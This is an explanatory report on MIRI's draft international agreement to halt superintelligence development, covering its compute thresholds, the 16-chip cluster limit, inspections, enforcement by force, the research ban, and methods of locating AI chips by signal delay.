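### Why the numbers are so low

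MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late. Scaling laws cannot predict particular abilities, and they assume that training methods and data quality stay the same.

Nobody knows how much compute is needed to train superintelligence. In a post explaining the thresholds, MIRI acknowledged that adopting them would mean "taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is too little with the methods that exist when the agreement begins. It would also mean gambling that 10^22 FLOP will remain too little even if someone secretly develops better methods afterward. MIRI compared the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

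The limit of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below the compute used to train several strong models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI considered models of this size safe with the methods of 2025 and wanted to leave a margin for better methods.

The cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow more capable models by the time the agreement took effect. MIRI expected that to happen in one to two years and cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP could then match one that would have taken 3 to 9 × 10^24 in 2025, so the cap would permit new models about as capable as DeepSeek-R1 or somewhat better. MIRI added that more recent data pointed to a much faster decline in the compute needed.

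The lower limit on post-training exists because companies have already published the weights of many models above the cap. Governments cannot stop people from running those models, but they may be able to stop anyone from improving them substantially. MIRI set the monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP because models trained with that much compute had so far seemed harmless and hobbyists would not reach it by accident. By monitoring medium-sized runs, officials could also see whether methods were still improving despite the agreement's ban on research.

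MIRI wanted the cap to prevent superintelligence, and kept it below the frontier only because it did not know how far above the frontier the danger begins. A higher cap would be easier to enforce, because larger training runs are easier to notice, but MIRI gave this little weight. It also did not try to set the cap so low that no new model could outperform the old ones, which someone worried about job losses might want.

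One reader of MIRI's post noted that the EU's threshold is ten times higher than the draft's training cap and California's is a hundred times higher, although both only impose duties on developers. The reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen those numbers for political reasons and expected resistance to a much lower one. Another reader thought superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about 27 hours, and concluded that no plan should depend on enforcing such a limit. If so, the agreement would fail, because the training would use a hundredth of the compute at which monitoring starts. Any other compute limit that does not restrict ordinary users would fail too.

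### The 16-chip line

The agreement regulates any cluster of AI chips faster than 16 H100s. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work on the same task over a network. Three standard eight-H100 servers in one building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that many, but MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says a well-funded university laboratory has about this much computing power. The book had mentioned a limit of eight of the best chips.

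Scher and colleagues chose the line to fit the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed. If training uses half of that, which they call realistic but optimistic, 16 chips perform

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second.

At that speed, they reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. This is 2.5 times as fast per chip as training at 40 percent of 16-bit speed. The owner of a small unregistered cluster could therefore break the reporting rule within about a week but would need an unusually long run to break the ban.

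The best feature of the design is that its chip limit is low enough to support its training cap. A training cap achieves little if people can legally own enough unmonitored chips to exceed it. Aguirre's plan starts chip controls at about 1,000 H100s, a threshold low enough to support a cap of 10^27 FLOP but far too high for a cap of 10^24.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) revises the draft agreement to also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The change is meant to make it harder to split one training run among many small sites. MIRI has not changed the training limits.

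### Moving the chips into declared sites

Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each country must find all its regulated clusters, place them in declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register lists each cluster's location, its chips (with serial numbers where possible) and how they are connected. Countries update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, which prevents owners from writing off chips and then repairing them.

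Under the draft, private companies could keep their chips. Large data centers would stay where they are and admit inspectors. Owners of small clusters would usually have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Inspectors could demand further consolidation if a country spread its chips over too many places.

The appendix on locating chips sets out a schedule that starts with the largest clusters.

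| H100s in cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last row contradicts the main text, which gives countries 120 days for every regulated cluster. The two-year deadline is probably more realistic about how hard small clusters are to find. The smallest regulated cluster would need those two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but one with 99 chips would need only about four months, so its owner could complete six illegal runs before the deadline. If MIRI is right that models of this size are safe with existing methods, a few such runs would not be a disaster unless the owner also had better methods.

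### Tracking new chips

Inspectors monitor new chips from the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, through packaging, testing and assembly, until the chips reach a declared site. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, because many data centers do not train AI and the few companies in the chip supply chain are easier to watch.

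Members would normally get permission to sell AI chips to one another. The agreement's governing council would have to approve sales of the machines that make chips, because a factory could supply a country long after it left the agreement, whereas a chip is useful for only a few years. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year to prevent stockpiling. The book's treaty had no such limit.

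By default, officials would refuse sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Sales of ordinary processors would also need authorization if the chips were made with a 28-nanometer or more advanced process, as phone and laptop chips are. Outsiders could still rent monitored AI chips inside member countries, though the draft allows the coalition to end that access.

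China would not accept Taiwan, the main chipmaker, as a member state, so Scher and colleagues suggest using Taiwan's nuclear arrangements as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Checking how owners use the chips

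Companies may continue to run existing models, but most chips that run models can also train them. Inspectors therefore need a way to check an owner's claim to be doing only inference. The agreement lists several:

- Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch the site.
- Instruments measure its power use, heat and network traffic.
- The operator declares what each chip is doing, and officials rerun some of the work to see whether the results match.
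- Mechanisms in or attached to the chips report their use or let the council turn them off.

Officials can also restrict the hardware so that training becomes impractical. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run one. Chips connected by slower cables could still run models but would be poorly suited to training them.

If inspectors cannot be sure how an owner is using the chips, the owner must switch them off and let the inspectors confirm they stay off. Because owners lose the use of their chips when inspectors are unsure, companies have a strong reason to help improve the inspection methods. The rule could also shut down much of the industry on the first day. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to monitor remotely, so inspectors would probably have to remain on site until better technology is available.

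Military and intelligence data centers might have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors than other data centers. Neither government is likely to sign without such a provision, but a secret state project would probably be housed in one of these data centers.

The task also gets harder if the agreement comes late. Scher and colleagues thought that the AI of August 2025 could do little toward creating superintelligence by itself, so inspectors would only have to look for training. Once existing models can do advanced AI research, inspectors would also have to check what users ask the models to do, which is harder and more intrusive.

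### A council of two

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council and could invite others. The Council could act only if all its members agreed, and any member could veto proposals from the Coalition Technical Body, the international staff that would maintain the rules and coordinate inspections.

| | Book's treaty | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
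| Vote for a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Main inspectors | A central international agency | The United States and China, with help from international staff |
| Information about declared training | The agency keeps it unless it finds a violation | The United States and China receive all of it |

The change makes the plan more realistic in one respect. Both powers would want to use their own intelligence services to verify compliance, whatever the plan's terms, and neither would gladly submit to decisions by a majority of 15 countries. But the change also weakens inspection of the two countries that matter most.

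A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site where a member suspects forbidden activity. Once the council approves, the host country has 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. The requesting country and the host must both approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

Because approval requires consensus, either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Under the book's treaty, too, the suspected country would have needed allies to stop an inspection. MIRI has since described random inspections as a safeguard against hidden networks of chips, but the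 draft allows challenge inspections only when there is credible information and the draft's own council agrees.

The agreement partly makes up for this with other sources of information. Countries may not interfere with one another's satellites and similar means of surveillance, and they must offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Confidentiality agreements could not stop an employee from reporting a secret data center. A country that vetoed an inspection of a suspicious building would confirm its rival's fears. The rival would then have to choose between accepting the risk and acting alone.

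### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Any member with credible evidence that a country or group is trying to build superintelligence may act alone against it. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, the agreement permits cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers.

The member must publicly explain its reasons, name its targets and say when it will stop. It may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate and not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. The council reviews each operation only afterward. A finding against the United States or China would presumably need that country's consent.

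The agreement's definitions broaden these powers by presuming that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to create superintelligence. In principle, a training run that costs a few million dollars could therefore lead to an airstrike. The proportionality requirement should prevent this when the run is obviously harmless, but the country considering the strike is the first to judge proportionality.

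Scher and colleagues argue that governments would use force against such a project with or without permission, as Israel and the United States did against Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Clear rules could make the threat more credible and its use less arbitrary. This resembles the deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but adds a written limit and a way to check compliance. MIRI has compared the coalition to a defensive military alliance.

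The rules apply to countries that never signed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in a couple of years. In a later post, MIRI proposed attracting other countries by offering them access to the coalition's computing clusters, technical help and a smaller share of the monitoring costs. Countries that stayed out would lose their supply of chips while their existing ones gradually wore out, and they would be banned from selling AI services to members.

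MIRI cited North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat such countries. North Korea is an awkward example because it built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and MIRI wants to prevent even one superintelligence. The better argument is that North Korea could produce its own plutonium, whereas hardly any country could make advanced AI chips if the United States, China and their close allies refused to supply it.

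### Is the 16-chip line too strict?

One reader calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Because those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested allowing clusters of 64 chips. Even if methods became ten times more efficient, such a cluster would still need about 50 years to match the 2025 frontier.

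MIRI replied that training with 8-bit numbers would be about twice as fast as the reader had assumed, and that they disagreed mainly about the cap. The reader wanted to keep hidden projects from matching the 2025 frontier, while MIRI wanted to keep them below 10^24 FLOP. At MIRI's assumed speed, 64 chips would reach that limit in about six months.

Sixteen chips could do little harm with the methods of 2025. The disagreement is about how much improvement in those methods to allow for. If the compute required falls threefold each year, a tenfold improvement takes 2.1 years, so the 64-chip limit would also depend on the research ban working soon after the agreement began. The 16-chip limit gives more protection if some research continues despite the ban, but it mainly burdens universities and small companies, which would have to move their chips or rent computing from someone else.

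### Can anyone find clusters this small?

MIRI admits that a 16-chip cluster "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Satellites and electricity records help find sites with 10,000 chips, but not a few servers in an office. To find the smallest clusters, the authorities would depend on owners' reports, sales records, payments for surrendered chips, undercover operations and informants. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16 chips.

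MIRI argues that most chips are in a few large facilities, so inspectors could secure most of the world's computing power within days, while a single overlooked cluster would need years to do anything dangerous. This holds as long as the overlooked clusters do not work together. If 60 sites with 16 H100s each trained one model together without losing any speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Slow connections would make such a network less efficient, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, frontier training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

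The line therefore matters mainly as a legal rule. It makes a hidden cluster suspicious even without proof of what the owner was training, and it gives the police a reason to act when an informant reports one.

### How quickly could a country break out?

The agreement leaves the world's AI chips intact, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start training at once. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues rejected this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and were optimistic that good monitoring and a firm response would be enough. Keeping the chips in known locations would also make it easier to disable them.

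At the speed in MIRI's tables, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. The largest models of 2025 used more compute than that and were not superintelligent, so a violator would have to go well beyond them. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the same chips about four months, long enough for other countries to notice and respond. A million chips could finish it in 12 days, and a government that controlled the largest data centers could collect that many. The violator could also save time by continuing to train an existing frontier model.

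The plan depends heavily on other countries being willing to attack a nuclear power's data centers within days or weeks. If they are not, the cap on yearly chip production and the slow cables between chips are more useful than the threat of force, because both delay a breakout without anyone having to order an attack.

### The danger of abuse

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, an earlier paper by members of the same team, proposed many of the same controls. The blog post *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) called it authoritarian and warned that chip tracking, remote shutdown and central data centers would give governments new surveillance powers that invite corruption.

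Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse central data centers, monitoring and the tracking of researchers. They suggest giving the authorities narrow powers, sharing control among countries and making the system transparent. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and keep some research secret. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivaled power.

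That reply is weaker than it seems, given MIRI's own premises. If nobody can control superintelligence, no small group will rule through it, so the risk of abuse has to be weighed against the risk of extinction. People who share MIRI's estimate of the danger will accept the risk of abuse, but those who consider extinction very unlikely have much less reason to.

The concern raised in the blog post is mostly about governments' power over their own citizens, but the agreement would also give the United States and China power over all other governments. The two countries would decide which others could buy AI chips, would see the training data of other countries' developers, and could veto any finding against themselves. They could also use these controls to protect their own companies from competition. The 15-member council in the book's treaty would have protected other countries more, but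 the United States and China, whose consent is essential, would have had less reason to join.

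## The research ban in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's training cap and 16-chip limit would lose their effect if researchers kept finding ways to train AI with less compute. The draft agreement therefore restricts that research too. It is the only one of the five main plans that limits what human researchers may study. Six months earlier, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) had listed as an open question which levers governments have besides compute and security.

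### Why the cap needs a research ban

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They justify the ban by arguing that AI would keep improving through better methods even if a treaty stopped the growth in computing power.

Some of that improvement is steady. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, work that takes 16 H100s today would take about five after a year, and a single chip after two and a half years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. (A later post by MIRI argues that the requirement may fall 60-fold a year for developers catching up with the frontier, in which case a single chip would be enough after eight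 months.)

Other improvements come suddenly. One estimate is that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar advance would let an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s do what had previously taken 115. Officials may get almost no warning that a sudden advance is making their limits out of date, though they get plenty when progress is steady.

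The last danger is that an approach other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) might succeed with far less computing, which would make the agreement's compute limits largely ineffective. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from much less data than AI does, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. The comparison does not show that anyone is close to finding them.

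A ban could help even if it only slowed progress. If the computing requirement fell 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, a task that needed 16 H100s would need only one after about seven years. Stretching that to 20 years would require the ban to hold the yearly factor to about 1.15, which means stopping most of the research.

### What researchers could no longer do

Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

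- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or sharply cut the compute it needs
- ways to train a model outside monitored sites or to evade the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The ban covers chip research because a data center with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide, and because new manufacturing methods might let someone make chips outside the monitored supply chain. Officials could add other fields, such as AI modeled on the brain, if those fields seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

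The Research Controls division, part of the agreement's international staff, would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue if governments monitored it and opened it to the division. Banned research would have to stop, and countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The agreement would forbid this many kinds of help because a project can cross borders. For example, a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

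Research on particular uses of AI would remain legal, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for specific tasks. The article does not mention alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. This research would be allowed only if it did not make general AI much more capable, but alignment work is hard to separate from work that improves capabilities. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots much more useful. The ban could therefore prohibit some of the research that the halt is meant to allow time for.

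It is also unclear how far the ban applies to inference. The article lists only training methods, but the commentary extends the ban to algorithms for running a model. Scher and colleagues note that someone might discover a prompting method that makes an old model perform much better. Anyone with a copy of the weights can experiment with prompts, so a ban on such experiments would be nearly impossible to enforce.

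### The list of approved techniques

Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would be allowed to use only techniques on a whitelist that the international staff would maintain. The whitelist would cover network design, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, how data is selected and generated, and how work is divided among chips.

Inspectors do not have to prove that a new method is dangerous, because a whitelist forbids any method that is not on it. If they find an unfamiliar technique in the training code, someone has probably done restricted research.

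Inspectors can review methods only in training runs that developers declare. A group with a secret method has no reason to show it to them, and the better the method, the more the group can achieve in runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody checks.

### Keeping track of the researchers

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, tells them what is restricted and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or now do related work. They could also track where those people work and place auditors in high-risk organizations, such as former AI laboratories. A researcher in France might have to answer questions from Chinese officials, perhaps with a French official present.

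Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe. They suggest that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also propose paying scientists to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for Soviet nuclear researchers from 1994.

How practical this is depends on how many people the authorities have to watch.

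| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Researchers critical to frontier AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

These figures are rough. Scher and colleagues estimated the technical staff by adding up the 2,708 contributors named in six developers' publications and allowing for companies that publish too little detail. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, guessed in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. Only a few thousand hardware researchers may be crucial, and monitoring their companies would be cheaper than following each person.

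Two large governments could plausibly keep track of the several thousand people who can build frontier models with the methods and budgets of 2025. But someone from the much larger group with only basic knowledge could find an approach that needs little computing. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice most large projects, but admit that an alternative approach might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

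The best argument for the ban is that a group doing banned research in secret would have to work almost alone. AI researchers now build on one another's papers, change employers and raise money openly. A secret group would lose most of this, and most researchers want legal, paid work. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that governments begin with funding and publication. Even a ban that some researchers evaded could slow the field a great deal, although it might not stop a state that gave its own scientists money and colleagues.

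The reporting system could help either the United States or China break out of the agreement faster. A researcher who accidentally discovers something restricted would report it through a secure national channel to the Research Controls division. The international staff must give all the information it receives to both countries. The two countries best able to build superintelligence would thus collect many of the best ideas for doing so, though neither would gain an advantage over the other.

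### How the limits would change

Article XIII lets the international staff test models from declared training runs to see whether the thresholds are still low enough. Staff could also check whether a developer is training a model to automate AI research. Because these models are allowed to use only approved techniques, the tests are better at revealing gradual improvements in known methods than at revealing a secret breakthrough.

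The staff propose changes to the limits, and either the United States or China can veto a proposal. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General, who heads the staff, can immediately change the compute thresholds, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it by consensus.

Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it protects the limits only if the research ban works. If training keeps needing less compute, a country that wants looser limits can veto each reduction in them. The Director-General is also in a weak position to resist, since the council appoints and can recall whoever holds the post.

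A conference of all members would review the agreement every three years, but only the council could amend it. Scher and colleagues say three years between reviews may be too long for a field that changes so quickly.

### Withdrawal and the end of the halt

The agreement has no expiry date. A country can leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a condition borrowed from arms control treaties, but it must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before leaving, the country must place its regulated chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under control approved by the council, or make them permanently unusable. Other members could still attack its AI projects afterward.

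These terms might restrain a small country, but the United States or China would have to give up a large part of its technology industry, and would have a veto over where the equipment went. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, which North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty illustrated. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, or putting important data centers in third countries. Even with these measures, a departing country's scientists would keep what they had learned.

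The articles do not define when the halt should end. Elsewhere in the paper, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions: alignment researchers have been solving problems for years, experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse exist, and a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to build it. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first.

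Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short. Some people expect AI to speed up alignment research enough to make a long halt unnecessary, but early AGI systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and people may be unable to trust or control them. A more capable system would have a better chance of solving it but would be more dangerous to build. The halt could also end if leaders came to believe that a secret project was about to succeed. They might then have to choose between accepting that risk and leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

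### Earlier bans on research

Scher and colleagues caution that the precedents they cite show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work. The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons "born secret", meaning secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government.

*Restricting Dangerous Research*, a review written in 2025, gives three reasons why nuclear secrecy was feasible in the early Cold War. A particular design could save a rival years of experiments, censors could recognize dangerous facts such as the amount of uranium a bomb needs, and anyone who had the facts still needed large plants to produce the material. AI fits these conditions poorly. Researchers take ideas with them when they change companies, the same method can be useful or dangerous depending on the context, and a developer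 can rent chips instead of building a plant. MIRI's chip controls would largely remove the last difference, so the ban is more likely to work with them than alone, though ideas would still be hard to contain and classify.

Cryptography is a less encouraging example. In 1954 the United States classified it as a munition, which made exporting it without permission a crime. Banks and software companies later needed encryption, academics published new methods, and in the 1990s activists printed algorithms on T-shirts. Phil Zimmermann put a free encryption program online. By 2000 the government had removed most of the restrictions. The controls had become unworkable because the knowledge was commercially valuable and easy to copy, which is already true of AI research.

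In 1974 American biologists asked colleagues to pause some genetic engineering experiments, and the next year scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed on safety rules. The pause reduced this research, but Soviet scientists continued it. In 2012 influenza researchers suspended work on how easily the H5N1 virus could spread among mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for a year. Both pauses were voluntary and short, and scientists gave up much less than they would under a ban that could last most of their careers.

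### Free speech and slow rules

The ban would be especially hard to defend in American courts. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that keeping AI research secret by law would be a "classic prior restraint", an order that forbids speech before it occurs. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A treaty would not remove this problem, because treaties cannot override the Constitution.

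A court accepted this argument in 1979, when it stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. The government also had direct evidence of what a nuclear bomb could do, while nobody can offer comparable evidence about superintelligence before someone builds it.

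In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, won the right to publish the code of an encryption program. *Restricting Dangerous Research* predicts that courts will protect new AI algorithms in the same way. Mark and Scher also think the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, though not model weights, but they note that the Bernstein decision does not bind other courts. They consider a licensing system for models easier to defend than secrecy for research.

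American procedures are also slow. No federal agency has the power to classify AI research in this way, so Congress would have to pass a law. An important new rule can then require a review of up to 90 days, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and another review of up to 90 days. The Director-General's emergency changes would expire long before these steps were finished. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt the agency from them.

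### Where applied research ends

Even with a sound legal basis, officials would have to decide which research to ban. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the earlier treaty, Scher acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI activities from dangerous ones.

The transformer shows how hard it is to set the scope of a research ban. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, which looks like the applied research that Article VIII encourages. A narrow ban could have let them continue until the method was public, while one broad enough to stop them would have covered much of machine learning. Scher and colleagues hope to spare fields outside AI, but accept that the ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

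Researchers could ask the Research Controls division whether a topic is banned, much as nuclear scientists can consult the agency that oversees American nuclear secrets. Many would probably avoid topics they were unsure about. This caution would help the ban work, since MIRI wants dangerous AI research to become socially unacceptable, but it would also discourage useful research that the agreement permits.

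### When AI does the research

The head counts rest on the assumption that AI research needs people. In 2026, leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other laboratories signed a statement saying that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, who can see this work inside their own companies. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published it in a newsletter.

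Automation weakens the ban because the agreement lets companies keep running existing models. A government could use thousands of copies of a model to develop better training methods in a data center that inspectors had approved for inference. Interviews and employment records would reveal little about such a project. If it needed five people instead of 500, far fewer people might report it.

Some of this research could happen outside monitored sites. The draft would let anyone own up to 16 H100s without monitoring, and the 671 billion published weights of DeepSeek-R1, stored at one byte each, fit easily in the memory of that many chips.

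AI systems that do research are easier to monitor than human researchers in one respect, because a data center can record every request they receive. AI companies already screen requests for help with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues are unsure how complete that screening is, or whether it would remain reliable as models improved. New training methods also have to be tested on chips, most of which the agreement would track. Inspection would be weakest at military and intelligence sites.

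Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in November 2025, but warned that delay could make it unworkable. They said that better AI or new ways of developing AI could make the agreement less effective, and that some advances would rule out reliable verification. The July 2026 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* repeats the warning about effectiveness.

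MIRI gives no date after which it would be too late, but more invasive checks on inference would be needed once a model could substantially automate AI development. If leaders of AI companies are right about how close that is, a government adopting the agreement now would need those checks almost from the start.

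## How well AI chips can be located, monitored and locked

MIRI's inspectors, Aguirre's remote governors and the license officers in *Superintelligence Strategy* would all have to find AI chips and learn who is using them, and some would also have to stop the chips. By December 2026, software could roughly locate a cooperating chip, and Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported chips. Methods for verifying how owners use their chips were less mature, and the locks that could enforce a training cap were still mostly proposals.

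### Locating a chip by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns it, which tells the server that this particular chip answered. If the round trip takes t milliseconds and the signal covers v kilometers per millisecond, the distance d to the chip satisfies

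**d ≤ v × t / 2**

Light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber and 300 in a vacuum. If a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets an answer 4 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away, or 400 if the signal went through fiber. The chip is therefore not in China, because even Hainan, the southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

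Signal delay can't pinpoint the building a chip is in, because the measured time includes more than travel. Cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Each unexplained millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the radius in fiber. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would require knowing the delay to within a third of a millisecond. It would be accurate enough to tell Singapore from China, but might not show which side of the border a data center is on if it is in Vietnam near China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which draws on interviews with seven professors, concludes that a system based on signal delay is practical and could help detect chips diverted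 to restricted countries.

If a chip answers late, investigators cannot confirm that it is nearby, but the network may just be slow. They would have to treat the late answer as a lead, not as proof that the chip has moved.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, studied the method in 2024. Its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which shares its title with another paper, found the method much less precise than GPS but much harder to falsify. IAPS thought a version that needs only new software would be feasible and fairly cheap. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that the method has since been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100s.

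A CSET study is the most thorough comparison of the alternatives. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three authors. The team assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only signal delay and physical inspections met all four criteria. GPS, video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software all fell short on security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. Feldgoise still wanted inspectors to follow up on leads.

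The method depends on each chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead. In small tests they recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but the method would have to tell millions of chips apart.

### Nvidia's location software

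American officials were already using a cruder method, secretly putting location trackers in chip shipments they considered likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers are little help once someone has unpacked the chips.

Nvidia introduced software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. The software estimates location from signal delay and data reported by the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside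 the United States to use the software. At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 data-center chips.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that this was a change of course for the company, which had opposed tighter controls. It is also a small start, since 100,000 covered chips, even if each were worth five H100s, would equal 2.5 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts as sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia has not given a date for the requirement or listed the chips it applies to. According to Voltgrid News, the software relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100 demonstration suggests that older chips can at least answer timed messages, though not that they can do so securely.

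The requirement is aimed at smuggling, so it makes sense to begin with small foreign cloud companies. A training cap would instead need to cover mainly the five big American companies that own most AI chips, because they could run the largest training jobs.

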